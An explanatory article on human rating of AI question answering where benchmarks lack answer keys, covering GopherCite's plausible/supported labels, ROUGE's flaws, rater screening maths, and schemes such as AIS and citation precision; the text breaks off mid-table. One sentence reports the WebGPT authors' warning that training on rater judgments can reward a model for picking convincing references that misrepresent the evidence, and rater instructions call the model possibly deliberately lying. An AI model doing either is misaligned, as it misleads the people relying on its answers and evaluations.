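# Human rating of factual answers when a benchmark has no ground truth

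## What is a benchmark without ground truth, and why are people paid to judge the answers?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare AI models. Most question-answering benchmarks come with *ground truth* (also called a reference answer or gold answer), which is an answer to each question that somebody has fixed in advance as correct. A program marks the model's answer against it. Some benchmarks have no ground truth, or have it for only part of what a model produces. Researchers who use them often pay people, called *raters*, to judge the answers. Raters are usually contractors hired through an online platform or a staffing firm.

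In 2022, DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, used human raters to test GopherCite, a language model that answers a question and supports the answer with a quote from a web page. The test questions came from two public datasets, ELI5 and Natural Questions. ELI5 has no useful answer key, and the key for Natural Questions does not fit the kind of answer GopherCite produces.

### Questions with many good answers

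The ELI5 dataset is named after "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One user asked why stale Oreos go soft while stale bread goes hard. The reply in the dataset explains that the cookie is drier than the air and absorbs moisture, while the bread is moister than the air and dries out. It ends with a tip about storing a slice of bread with the cookies. Someone else could answer just as well by explaining the roles of the sugar in the cookie and the starch in the bread, at half the length and without the tip. A grader who treated the Reddit reply as the only correct answer would have to mark this answer wrong.

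Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) collected 272,000 such questions for *ELI5*. They kept a question if it and at least one reply each had at least two more up-votes than down-votes, and they used the highest-scoring reply as the reference. For 63% of the questions, at least one other reply also passed this threshold, so the reference is often the most popular of several acceptable replies. Replies are also long, averaging 130 words. When the team read 500 of the references, about one in twenty did not fully answer the question.

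*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), a dataset from Google Research, started from queries that people had typed into Google. For each query, an annotator looked at one Wikipedia page, selected the passage that answers it (the long answer) and, where possible, picked out a few words within the passage (the short answer). For a query about the colour of John Wilkes Booth's hair, the short answer is "jet-black", which a program can grade.

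Even this kind of answer key has gaps. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had five annotators mark every development and test question because real queries often have several acceptable answers. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) measured how such gaps affect scores, using human judgments of 12 systems' answers to 301 questions from a version of Natural Questions. The key gave "Peking" as the former name of Beijing, so exact matching rejected "Jicheng", which is also correct. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that tends to reply in full sentences, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% when people judged the same answers. The version of InstructGPT with sample questions in its prompt ranked near the bottom by exact match, at 33.9%, but first by human judgment, at 75.8%.

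Researchers can add a missing synonym to an answer key, as Kamalloo and colleagues did, but they cannot prepare verdicts on the evidence a model quotes, because they do not know beforehand which sentence from which web page it will choose. When GopherCite was asked about a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team, it answered "Castleford" and quoted a page stating that Castleford is home to the Castleford Tigers. A key that listed Castleford would mark the answer right, but the quote mentions neither the river nor the county, and the raters judged it insufficient. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), the paper on GopherCite, gives the "lack of ground truth targets" as the reason for paying contractors.

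Natural Questions does contain pairs of roughly the right kind, each with a short answer and the passage around it. Menick and colleagues showed those pairs to raters as though another system had written them, and the raters accepted 83.5%. Some of the rejected pairs may have had incorrect answers, since experts who reviewed the original annotations judged only 84% of the short answers correct. Others were surely rejected because the raters had a different task from the annotators. The annotators had marked where the answer appeared on a page, whereas the raters had to decide whether the passage would convince a reader.

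### Why counting shared words fails

Exact matching doesn't work for ELI5, so researchers at first scored answers by their overlap with a reference text. They usually used ROUGE-L, a measure from research on automatic summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that sequence has L words, the model's answer has m words and the reference has n words, then precision P is L/m, recall R is L/n, and the score is 2PR/(P + R), which papers usually multiply by 100.

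Suppose the reference is "Cookies gain moisture from the air". The false answer "Cookies lose moisture to the air" scores 67 because four of its six words appear in the same order in the reference, which also has six words. The true answer "They soak up water vapour" shares no words with the reference and scores 0. Over a long answer, such chance matches and mismatches could in principle average out.

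Similarity to human replies does not show that an answer is good. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) demonstrated this by deliberately scoring nonsense. The version of ELI5 it used has about twelve human replies per question, and an answer gets credit for whichever reply it matches best. One dummy entry repeated the question five times, and another gave the reply to a different question, chosen at random. The paper compared these with two published systems that look up documents before they write, RAG and BART + DPR, and with its own system, which led the public leaderboard at the time.

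| What Krishna and colleagues scored | ROUGE-L on the validation questions |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| Reply to a random other question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| The question, repeated five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human reply, against the other human replies | 21.2 |
| Their own system | 24.4 |

By this measure, the machine wrote better answers than people did. The team then showed volunteers the machine's answer beside the longest human reply, in random order. The volunteers preferred the human reply 68% of the time and the machine's 14%, with ties making up the rest. The human figure in the table may be too low, because Reddit users can read earlier replies and may avoid repeating them, which would reduce the overlap between human replies. But that doesn't explain why both published systems scored lower than a repeated question.

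The results that Fan and colleagues reported two years earlier show the same problem. Their best text-writing model scored 23.1 on ROUGE-L, while a model that copied sentences from web pages scored 17.5. But when the researchers checked a sample of answers against the source documents, they found 40% of the copied answers accurate and only 19% of the written ones. Crowdworkers still preferred the written answers in 57% of comparisons, so they were not responding to accuracy alone. Fan's team had cautioned that ROUGE could not rank a copying system against a writing one.

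In another experiment, Krishna and colleagues replaced the documents their system had retrieved with random Wikipedia paragraphs. ROUGE-L went from 24.4 to 24.2, and volunteers had no clear preference between the two sets of answers. The system had hardly been using its documents, and without this experiment, neither the overlap score nor asking volunteers which answer was better would have revealed that. Anyone who wants to know whether the evidence supports an answer has to ask about the evidence separately.

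Overlap scores stayed in use anyway. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined methods for detecting hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. It found that ROUGE, an overlap score, passed some incorrect answers and failed some correct ones across all the datasets and models it covered. Detection methods looked much better when evaluated with ROUGE than with a measure closer to human judgment.

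### Criteria, people or another model

Researchers who lack a usable answer key can write down what a good answer must contain, pay people to judge the answers, or have a language model judge them. Many projects combine these methods.

Written criteria are the closest substitute for an answer key. For ELI5, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, had InstructGPT write three short claims per question and a second model check how many of them followed from the answer under test. More recent benchmarks have experts write the criteria. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) has 2,593 criteria for open-ended research questions, all written and reviewed by people. *LifeSearch* (2026) has 4,014 pass-or-fail requirements, about 20 per task. For recommendations and similar tasks, the requirements are worded so that different good answers can pass.

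Writing grading criteria in advance takes hours of expert time for every question, but researchers can reuse the criteria for each new model. This approach suits questions where experts can predict some of what a good answer will contain. It helps less when a model picks a quote from the live web, because experts can only require in advance that the quote support the answer, and a person or a program must still judge whether it does.

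Researchers can pay people to judge answers without knowing the correct answer in advance. They do need clear instructions, suitable recruits and money, and they need them again for each new model or version. Gao and colleagues built their automatic method because they considered human evaluation expensive and hard to reproduce. Raters also find the work hard. In the 2021 study by Krishna and colleagues, the volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, took about two minutes per pair of answers. They said they often did not know the subject well enough to assess correctness, and that partly right answers were particularly hard to judge. Krishna and colleagues still concluded that human evaluation was necessary, and two years later Kamalloo and colleagues saw no substitute for it.

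In principle, a quote makes the rater's job easier. The rater can compare the answer with a sentence or two of evidence, without having to know about Yorkshire rugby or look it up. Menick and colleagues gave this as a reason for having the model quote a passage instead of linking to a whole page, as other systems do.

The third option is a *model judge*, a language model that rates answers in place of a person. It is cheap and quick and can rate any number of answers, but someone has to measure how often it is wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists systematic errors, such as sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers, and notes that many evaluation pipelines still treat the judge's output as ground truth. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tests judges by comparing their verdicts with reference judgments,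 so it still depends indirectly on an answer key. *FrontierScience* (2026) combines a judge with written criteria. Experts write a 10-point marking scheme for each research question, OpenAI's GPT-5 applies it, and seven points count as success.

None of this is standardized yet. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large collection of human preferences between long answers, still describes evaluating such answers as challenging because there are no standardized metrics.

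### From ratings to a percentage

An *item* is what a person rates, which can be a single claim, a sentence or a whole answer. For GopherCite, an item was an answer with its quote, and raters decided whether the answer was *plausible* and whether it was *supported*. A plausible answer is a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question, whether or not it is true. A supported answer comes with enough evidence to convince a reader that the whole answer is true.

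Menick and colleagues recruited GopherCite's raters through a crowdsourcing platform, admitting only people in the United Kingdom who had English as their first language and at least an undergraduate degree. The raters were educated general readers, not specialists in the questions' subjects.

People disagree about items, so researchers usually collect several independent ratings of each and reduce them to one label. They usually do this by *majority vote*, choosing the label that most of the item's raters gave. Kamalloo and colleagues had two people judge each of 1,490 answers and called in a third for the 202 on which they differed. Some researchers collect only one rating per item. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) points out that Krishna's team did this, as did the makers of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that browses the web for its answers.

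GopherCite's answers to Natural Questions got three ratings each. Its ELI5 answers got six, because the researchers expected to discard ratings from people who failed an attention check. If an even number of ratings produced a tie, it counted against the answer.

When raters judge two properties, the result can depend on whether they vote on each property separately or on the combined judgment. If one rater finds an answer both supported and plausible, another finds it only supported, and a third finds it only plausible, the answer passes each separate vote by two to one. It fails a vote on the combined judgment, because only one rater thinks it has both properties. Menick and colleagues describe their tie rule in terms of the combined judgment, which is the stricter way to count.

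If k of n questions end up with the label "supported and plausible", the *supported-and-plausible rate* is 100 × k/n. GopherCite's best rate was 66.9% on ELI5, or 81 of 121 questions, and 80.0% on Natural Questions, or 92 of 115. Both datasets contain thousands of test questions, but the researchers had raters judge only a small *test subset* of each, partly to keep the cost down.

Two further terms describe how good the labels are. *Agreement* is how often raters give the same item the same label, sometimes corrected for matches expected by chance. *Rater accuracy* is how often a rater's label matches one that someone else established independently and more carefully. High agreement does not guarantee high accuracy. If three raters all overlook that the Castleford quote never mentions the river, they will agree perfectly on the wrong label.

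## How do raters decide whether an answer is plausible and supported?

Menick and colleagues showed each GopherCite rater a question and two possible answers. Each answer appeared in a blue box, like a message from a chatbot, next to a grey box with a quote and the title of the page it came from. The rater marked each answer as plausible or not and as supported or not, picked the better answer, and explained the choice in at least seven words.

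The researchers needed comparisons mainly for training. They used the raters' preferences to train a *reward model*, a smaller language model that predicts which of two answers a rater will prefer. They used its scores to train GopherCite further and to pick the best of several draft answers to a question. Raters used the same screen in the final tests, and the researchers calculated the headline scores from the marks for plausible and supported.

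### What raters could and could not use

Menick and colleagues told raters not to use Google or any other outside tool. They also left the web address off the screen because they wanted raters to assess the quote by itself, not research the question. This saves time and gives everyone who rates an item the same evidence. But a rater can't see who runs the website or whether the next paragraph contradicts the quote.

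Raters could rely on the quotes being real because software limited GopherCite, as it wrote each quote, to sequences of words that occurred in the source page. The researchers encouraged raters to be suspicious of everything else. In the instructions, they called the model "untrustworthy" and warned that an answer might be off-topic, false or even a deliberate lie.

They took the opposite approach to the evidence, telling raters to treat every quote as coming from Wikipedia and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. That works when all the quotes do come from Wikipedia, but GopherCite's best scores on both datasets came from versions that quoted pages from anywhere on the web. The published instructions contain no rule for doubtful websites. When asked where wild-caught sockeye salmon come from, GopherCite answered the Pacific off Alaska and quoted a seller's description of its own fish.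 The raters judged the answer both plausible and supported, although the quote covers only one company's stock.

If only one of the two answers was both plausible and supported, raters had to prefer it. Otherwise they could favour the answer that was more helpful, took less reading or used more natural English. They could call a tie if the answers were nearly identical and either both good or both bad, or say they were unsure, but the researchers asked them to try to find a reason to choose. Software shuffled the order of the answers.

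Rating answers in pairs may affect the plausibility and support marks as well as the preferences. A weak quote could look sufficient next to an irrelevant one, and a rater who has already decided which answer is better may be tempted to mark it plausible and supported.

### The two labels

An answer is not plausible if it would be off-topic or incoherent as a reply in a conversation, or if the rater can't tell whether it makes sense.

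An answer counts as supported only if the evidence backs all of it, so one unproven detail makes it fail. It also fails if the evidence is irrelevant, if the rater needs any further information, or if the rater knows that the answer is false. So raters may use their own knowledge to reject an answer but not to fill a gap in the evidence. Two careful raters can therefore disagree about an item because one knows more about the subject.

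The table gives some of the ratings that Menick and colleagues published. They picked the first two examples to illustrate successes and failures, and drew the others at random from their test questions.

| Question | GopherCite's answer | What was in the quote | Plausible? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was the day that the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3"? | Saturday 17 March 1977 | Lines from the poem, with no date | Yes | No |
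| Why do strawberries have their seeds on the outside? | Because they are the only fruit that does | The same statement, and the number of seeds | No | Yes |
| What is the most famous building in Rennes? | Rennes Cathedral | A description of the cathedral as a church and historic monument | Yes | No |
| What makes Swiss watches so sought after? | They cover the entire price range | A statement that they cover the entire price range | Yes | Yes |
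| Do Tor websites get free domains? | No, they use pseudo-domain names ending in .onion | An explanation of .onion names | No | Yes |

GopherCite answered a "when" question about Llanelli's rugby win over New Zealand at Stradey Park by giving a date and quoting "9-3", a Welsh poem about the match. Raters found the answer plausible because a date is the right kind of reply to a "when" question. But the quoted lines describe only the empty streets, the victory and the pubs running dry. Raters could see that this evidence contained no date without knowing that the answer was also wrong. The match took place on 31 October 1972.

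The strawberry answer has the opposite fault. The quote supports it almost word for word, but the answer only restates the question, so the person asking still wouldn't know the reason. A rater who looked only at the evidence would have passed it, which is why the researchers also needed the plausibility label.

The remaining examples are less clear. The quote about Rennes Cathedral doesn't show that it is the city's most famous building, and the raters rejected the answer as unsupported. The quote about Swiss watches doesn't show that people want them because of their range of prices, yet the raters accepted that answer. On a strict reading of "the whole answer", both should fail. Different groups of raters judged the two items, which may explain the difference, but a single group could easily be this inconsistent. The Tor answer looks like a reasonable reply, but perhaps the raters thought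 it avoided saying whether the domains are free.

Even so, two narrow questions are probably easier to answer consistently than one broad question about quality. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether a chatbot had broken rules about harmful statements. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.53 when raters judged specific rules and 0.37 when they judged the same conversations against a general rule about harm. This supports GopherCite's two labels only indirectly, because the raters were judging harm rather than evidence.

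The same paper introduced Sparrow, DeepMind's conversational successor to GopherCite. Glaese and colleagues reused both labels, adding to the definition of plausible that the answer "could be true". They also noted that raters who mark an answer as supported and plausible are not judging its correctness outright or checking it against other sources. DeepMind had been less careful about this distinction when it announced GopherCite. In *GopherCite*, a blog post for general readers, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) reported that participants found the model's answers to fact-seeking questions correct, with satisfactory evidence, about 80% of the time.

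### Choosing the raters

All the raters were UK graduates with English as their first language, and some also had to pass an entrance test. For the test, Menick and colleagues first rated 20 comparisons themselves, using questions from the training part of Natural Questions. They then gave the same comparisons to 100 crowdworkers and kept those who agreed with them at least 85% of the time, calling them "super raters". According to the paper's appendix, raters had to reach that level separately for plausible, for supported and for the preference between answers, leaving out ties. The main text mentions only the preference. The first round admitted 24 people, and three more rounds brought the pool to 113.

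Twenty comparisons is a short test, and luck affects the result. Suppose a rater would agree with the researchers on a proportion p of all such comparisons if the test went on forever. To pass one criterion, the rater needs at least 17 matches out of 20, and the chance of getting them is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 17, 18, 19 and 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 comparisons match. A rater whose true agreement is 75% gets through about 23% of the time, and one at 90% gets through about 87% of the time.

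The test may have been somewhat more discriminating than that. Each comparison contains two answers, so 20 comparisons could provide 40 marks for plausibility and 40 for support, but the paper doesn't specify how the researchers counted them. The table shows the chances under both ways of counting. The last column is for a different check, which required three correct answers out of four.

| Rater's true agreement | Gets at least 17 of 20 | Gets at least 34 of 40 | Gets at least 3 of 4 |
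|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 23% | 10% | 74% |
| 80% | 41% | 29% | 82% |
| 85% | 65% | 61% | 89% |
| 90% | 87% | 90% | 95% |

The quality of the admitted raters also depends on who applied. If 80 of 100 applicants had a true agreement rate of 75% and the other 20 had a rate of 90%, about 18 of the weaker group and 17 of the stronger group would score at least 17 out of 20. About half of those admitted would therefore be weaker raters who got lucky.

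The actual screen was harder to pass by luck because it had three criteria. If a rater's results on the three were independent, someone who agreed with the researchers 75% of the time on each would pass about 1% of the time, and someone who agreed 90% of the time would pass about 65% of the time. The results can't be fully independent, since raters had to base their preference partly on the other two labels, so the true chances probably lie between these figures and those in the table. Menick and colleagues don't report how often the admitted raters agreed with them on new comparisons, which would have shown how well the screen worked.

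Every experiment began with the four-question check, which both super raters and newcomers took. The researchers wrote questions that should be easy for anyone who had understood the task. After each one, they showed the rater the right answer and the reason for it, so the check also taught the task. They threw out the data of anyone who got fewer than three right, and about 85% of people passed. As the last column of the table shows, a check this short removes people who are confused or inattentive, but it can't separate good raters from mediocre ones.

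Super raters judged the answers to Natural Questions and produced all of GopherCite's training data. For ELI5, Menick and colleagues recruited a wider pool with no super raters and relied on the attention check alone.

### Three votes or six

The ELI5 vote is slightly stricter than the Natural Questions vote because it uses six ratings per answer instead of three, and a tie counts as a failure. An answer that exactly half of all possible raters would accept needs two of three votes on Natural Questions, and it passes 50% of the time. On ELI5 it needs four of six, and it passes only 34% of the time, because 22 of the 64 equally likely combinations of votes contain four or more in favour. If one ELI5 rater fails the attention check and five votes remain, the chance returns to 50%. The difference is negligible for answers that nearly everyone would accept or reject.

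A majority vote can also correct some of the individual raters' mistakes. If each of three raters gives the right label with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). That is 84% for raters who are right 75% of the time, and 97% for raters who are right 90% of the time.

Raters don't make mistakes independently, because the same confusing items tend to mislead all of them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project in which paid workers compared summaries, provides a rough check on the formula. Individual workers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. The majority of three workers agreed with them 77% of the time, less than the 81% the formula would have given. Some of the shortfall may come from the researchers' own inconsistency, since a vote can't match a standard that varies.

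### Whose judgment does the score reflect?

Menick and colleagues selected raters who agreed with them, so the score on Natural Questions reflected their own idea of good evidence. A rater who was consistently stricter or more lenient than they were would have failed the test. The score is best read as an estimate of how often the researchers would have accepted GopherCite's answers if they had had time to judge them all.

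"Supported" is a technical term here, with a definition that the researchers made up, so raters have to understand that definition to apply it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers in that field began working closely with their raters after early projects found that paid workers' labels didn't match what the researchers had wanted. OpenAI screened its raters for InstructGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build language models, describes the main criterion as agreement with the developers, both in flagging sensitive content and in ranking answers. That survey found no further information of this kind for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later work.

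But if the researchers have a blind spot, they will tend to select raters who share it, and agreement can rise while accuracy doesn't.

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, screened 200 crowdworkers for judging summaries. Workers had to match the researchers' ratings of three summaries on six yes-or-no properties, with at most one mistake, and 26 did. Only 12 of them then finished a tedious trial job that took about an hour. Eight screened workers completed the next task, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for unscreened workers. But on 50 questions, the correlation between screened workers and experts was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the workers were accurate. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their procedure secured agreement but didn't guarantee correctness.

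GopherCite's screening test should have been a better predictor of how well people would rate answers than Zhang and colleagues' test, because Menick and colleagues tested people on the same task they would later do. Zhang and colleagues tested people on one set of properties and then had them rate another.

Screening raters may make little difference to the results. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers and didn't screen them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on that model, reports that this group had similar preferences to the screened group and also strongly favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3. The unscreened raters agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened raters did, 77.3% of the time against 72.6%. In the 2020 summary project, leaving out the workers with poorer agreement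 didn't help. But both projects asked people which text they preferred, which is a looser question than whether a quote proves an answer. Screening may matter more when raters have to learn a definition.

The summary project also casts some doubt on the 85% threshold. Its researchers agreed only about 73% of the time, so most of them would have failed a test as strict as GopherCite's on that task. Judging evidence against a written definition is presumably easier, and the 20 comparisons may have been fairly clear cases. If so, high agreement on them would be weak evidence of how raters judge borderline answers such as the one about Swiss watches.

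Another complication on Natural Questions is that the super raters who graded GopherCite had also provided the preferences it was trained on. The InstructGPT team measured how much this kind of overlap could matter for a reward model by dividing their raters into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferences of raters they had been trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time, a small advantage. The ELI5 scores don't have this problem, because none of those raters had contributed training data.

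### The scores and the controls

Menick and colleagues had raters judge GopherCite's answers. For Natural Questions, they also had raters judge reference answers paired with good or bad evidence, without telling them which was which. These control conditions test the raters as much as the system. If raters were marking an answer "supported" because it looked right, they would do so whatever the quote was.

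| Answer and evidence (Natural Questions) | Accepted, out of 115 | Supported-and-plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer, random sentence from the Wikipedia page | 4 | 3.5% |
| Reference answer, first sentence of the page | 22 | 19.1% |
| Reference answer, sentence with the most similar wording | 59 | 51.3% |
| FiD-DPR, a leading question-answering system of the time | 67 | 58.3% |
| GopherCite, first draft | 58 | 50.4% |
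| GopherCite, best of 64 drafts | 92 | 80.0% |
| Reference answer, reference passage | 96 | 83.5% |

The first three rows and the last use the same answers with different evidence. The acceptance rate goes from 3.5% to 83.5%, so the raters were clearly reading the quotes. They may have been right to accept even the four random sentences, because some Wikipedia pages are so short that a random sentence has a fair chance of containing the answer. A page's first sentence does better because it often covers the basic facts people search for.

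These controls are good at catching raters who don't read the evidence, but less useful for subtler errors. A random sentence is usually easy to reject, while the Castleford quote takes more care because it was about the right town and sport but left out the river. The sentences with the most similar wording must include many such near misses. But nobody independently checked how many of them were sufficient, so the 51.3% can't be turned into an error rate.

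The reference answers with their own passages are the closest thing to an upper limit on the score. GopherCite's best version came within four questions of them, well inside the margin of error. But that limit is not very strict. The experts working with Kwiatkowski and colleagues accepted 84% of the short answers, calling 51% correct and 33% correct but debatable. If the questions in GopherCite's test subset were similar, raters who accepted 83.5% of the reference pairs must have accepted many that a reasonable person could dispute.

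ELI5 had no trusted answers with evidence attached, so Menick and colleagues couldn't run the same controls there. The ELI5 raters had also taken only the short attention check. For both reasons, there is less direct evidence that they read the quotes carefully, although their ratings separated the systems by a wide margin.

| System (ELI5) | Accepted, out of 121 | Supported-and-plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
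| Gopher, the underlying model, choosing its own quotes | 25 | 20.7% |
| Gopher, with quotes chosen by word overlap | 51 | 42.1% |
| GopherCite, first draft | 56 | 46.3% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 drafts | 81 | 66.9% |

Generating many drafts and using the reward model to choose among them raised GopherCite's score on Natural Questions by 30 percentage points. Most of this improvement was probably real, because the same method added 21 points on ELI5, where the reward model had not been trained on the raters' judgments. On Natural Questions, it had been trained on judgments from the super raters who scored the answers, so the gain there could partly reflect their particular preferences.

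Raters judged around 90% of the answers to Natural Questions plausible, since a name or a date is nearly always a reasonable reply to a question that asks for one. Whether an answer was both plausible and supported therefore depended almost entirely on whether the evidence supported it. Fewer of the ELI5 answers were plausible, because explanations are harder to get right.

GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when the reward model gave its best draft a low score. When it did so for about 30% of the questions, the share of its other answers that raters judged plausible and supported rose above 90% on Natural Questions and above 80% on ELI5.

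Counting ties as half, raters preferred GopherCite's answers to the Natural Questions reference pairs 49.5% of the time. Against popular Reddit answers that included links, the figure was 42.9%. For that comparison, the researchers merged each answer and its quote into one text, to make it look more like a Reddit post, and no longer asked whether the answer was supported. They noticed that people often chose by an answer's structure rather than its content. One rater said it was hard to decide when both answers gave much the same information in different words.

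The 66.9% on ELI5 may be a little high. Menick and colleagues tried picking the best answer from different numbers of drafts and reported the number that scored best, 16 for ELI5 and 64 for Natural Questions. The best of several noisy scores is usually partly luck, so it tends to fall when someone repeats the measurement. Glaese and colleagues repeated it a few months later, when they compared Sparrow with GopherCite. They used the same screen, procedure and number of ELI5 questions, and again took the best of 16 drafts. GopherCite scored 59%. Each score has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so chance alone could explain the drop.

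## How else can support be defined and scored?

Menick and colleagues asked GopherCite's raters to judge, yes or no, whether one quote on the screen supported a whole answer. Other researchers have had raters judge single sentences or claims. Some let raters open the cited page or look for evidence themselves, and some asked for a grade or a preference between two answers. These choices affect the result so much that percentages from different schemes can't be compared directly.

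### WebGPT, LaMDA and Sparrow

WebGPT collects passages from web pages and cites them in a paragraph-length answer. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave contractors two answers to the same question, each with its references. Contractors rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well they supported each claim, and compared the answers on several qualities. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Finally, contractors compared how useful the answers were on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The full procedure took about ten minutes.

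For most of the project, contractors had to make only this last choice in nine comparisons out of ten, and the headline results are preferences. Contractors preferred WebGPT's answers to answers people wrote using the same browser 56% of the time. A new group of contractors preferred WebGPT's answers to the top Reddit answers 69% of the time, but for that test the researchers removed WebGPT's references and told the contractors to check facts with a search engine. Neither percentage measures how many answers had adequate evidence, because contractors could prefer one of two badly supported answers.

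Nakano and colleagues also warned that if raters see only the references the model chose, training rewards the model for choosing convincing ones, even when they misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

Google's conversational model LaMDA had to meet a test with no such limit on the evidence. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, had three crowdworkers judge each of 784 replies. The crowdworkers marked whether a reply made any factual claims and, if it did, whether they could verify them by checking a known source. The paper defines two scores with the same numerator:

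- groundedness = replies whose claims have support ÷ replies that make claims about the outside world
- informativeness = replies whose claims have support ÷ all replies

If 60 of 100 replies make claims and 45 of those have support, groundedness is 45/60, or 75%, and informativeness is 45/100, or 45%. A chatbot that mostly makes small talk can be highly grounded while giving little information. LaMDA's groundedness was 73.2%. Its "citation accuracy" was 65%, but this is only the share of replies that gave a web address when they needed one. The definition doesn't require the page to support the claim.

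For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues kept GopherCite's two labels, supported and plausible, but first asked raters, before they saw any reply, whether the system should search the internet. When raters said yes, Sparrow provided evidence 84% of the time. Raters judged 78% of the 220 replies with evidence both supported and plausible, so about 66% (0.84 × 0.78) of the turns that needed evidence got a reply that passed. When Sparrow gave no evidence on a turn where raters had asked for it, they decided about half the time, after reading the reply, that it hadn't been needed.

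When Glaese and colleagues repeated the ELI5 test, GopherCite scored 59% and Sparrow 54%, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet raters preferred Sparrow's answers to GopherCite's 63% of the time (90% confidence interval: 56% to 70%). Raters evidently liked something about Sparrow's answers other than the evidence, so a preference rate is a poor substitute for a support rate.

### The "according to" test

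Each of these projects defined support in its own way. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition for general use, called *Attributable to Identified Sources* (AIS). Under AIS, a statement s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s".

Raters apply the test in two stages. They first read the model's statement and any earlier conversation, without seeing the source, and decide whether they can interpret everything in the statement. If they can, they see the source and decide whether it fully supports the statement. As with GopherCite, one unsupported detail makes the whole output fail.

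If someone asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out and a chatbot replies, "He was 25 years old", the reply means in context that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A passage that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the reply, although the rater has to do the subtraction. If the chatbot had replied "it was 25", the rater should stop at the first stage. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at that stage because raters who can see it tend to use it to work out what an unclear reply means.

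GopherCite's raters had to reject any answer they knew to be false, but under AIS, a rater who knows that the source is wrong should still accept a statement that reports it accurately. Researchers who care about source quality therefore have to measure it separately.

The interpretability stage can matter as much as the attribution stage. Nine trained, full-time raters judged several systems' outputs, with five people rating each item. One small version of T5, a Google language model, produced interpretable replies to only 43.0% of the questions in a conversational dataset, but 82.6% of those replies were attributable. After further training, the figures rose to 99.0% and 87.9%. The attribution score increased by only about five percentage points, but the share of all replies that passed both stages rose from about 36% to 87%.

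Rashkin and colleagues also had raters judge human-written reference texts. Of the interpretable summaries that journalists wrote for their own news articles, only 54.1% were attributable to the article. A benchmark that used those summaries as ground truth could reward a model for adding details that the article doesn't contain.

The definition leaves open how much background knowledge an "ordinary reader" has. A passage listing the running times of three films supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy. When two of the researchers rated a sample, they were stricter than the hired raters when a source left out such information. For example, the hired raters accepted an answer about John Mayer's charity, but the researchers rejected it because the source called him only "Mayer".

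*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) turned AIS into a test for short answers. A system answers a question and points to one Wikipedia paragraph. The answer passes if most of its five raters say yes at both stages. The system's score is the percentage of its answers that pass, measured on 1,000 randomly chosen questions from Natural Questions.

Because these questions also have an answer key, Bohnet and colleagues could compare the two ways of marking. The best of their systems that searched for paragraphs before answering matched the key on 41.1% of questions, while 65.5% of its answers passed the raters' test. Another system used a large language model to produce both the answer and the address of a Wikipedia page from memory. It matched the key more often, on 50.1% of questions, but only 46.0% of its answers passed. Across all the systems that people rated,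 the correlation between the two scores was 0.45. Some of the mismatch came from outdated or missing answers in the key.

### Counting sentences and citations

A yes-or-no rule for the whole answer gives the same score to an answer with one unsupported sentence out of ten as to an answer with all ten unsupported. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) instead uses two measures that count sentences and citations.

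*Citation recall* is the percentage of sentences about the outside world that have full support from their own citations. Raters decide this with the AIS test, reading the cited web pages. *Citation precision* is the percentage of citations that support the sentence they accompany:

precision = (F + P) / N

Here N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their sentence on their own. P is the number that support only part of their sentence, counted only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does so alone. Giving credit for these partial citations avoids penalizing a system for combining information from several pages.

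Raters grade each citation as full, partial or no support. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, later used a three-level scale too.

Suppose a model answers the question about Oreos and bread from the ELI5 dataset with four sentences and three citations:

| Sentence | Citation | What the cited page contains |
|---|---|---|
| An Oreo is drier than the air, so it absorbs moisture and softens. | Page A | The same explanation |
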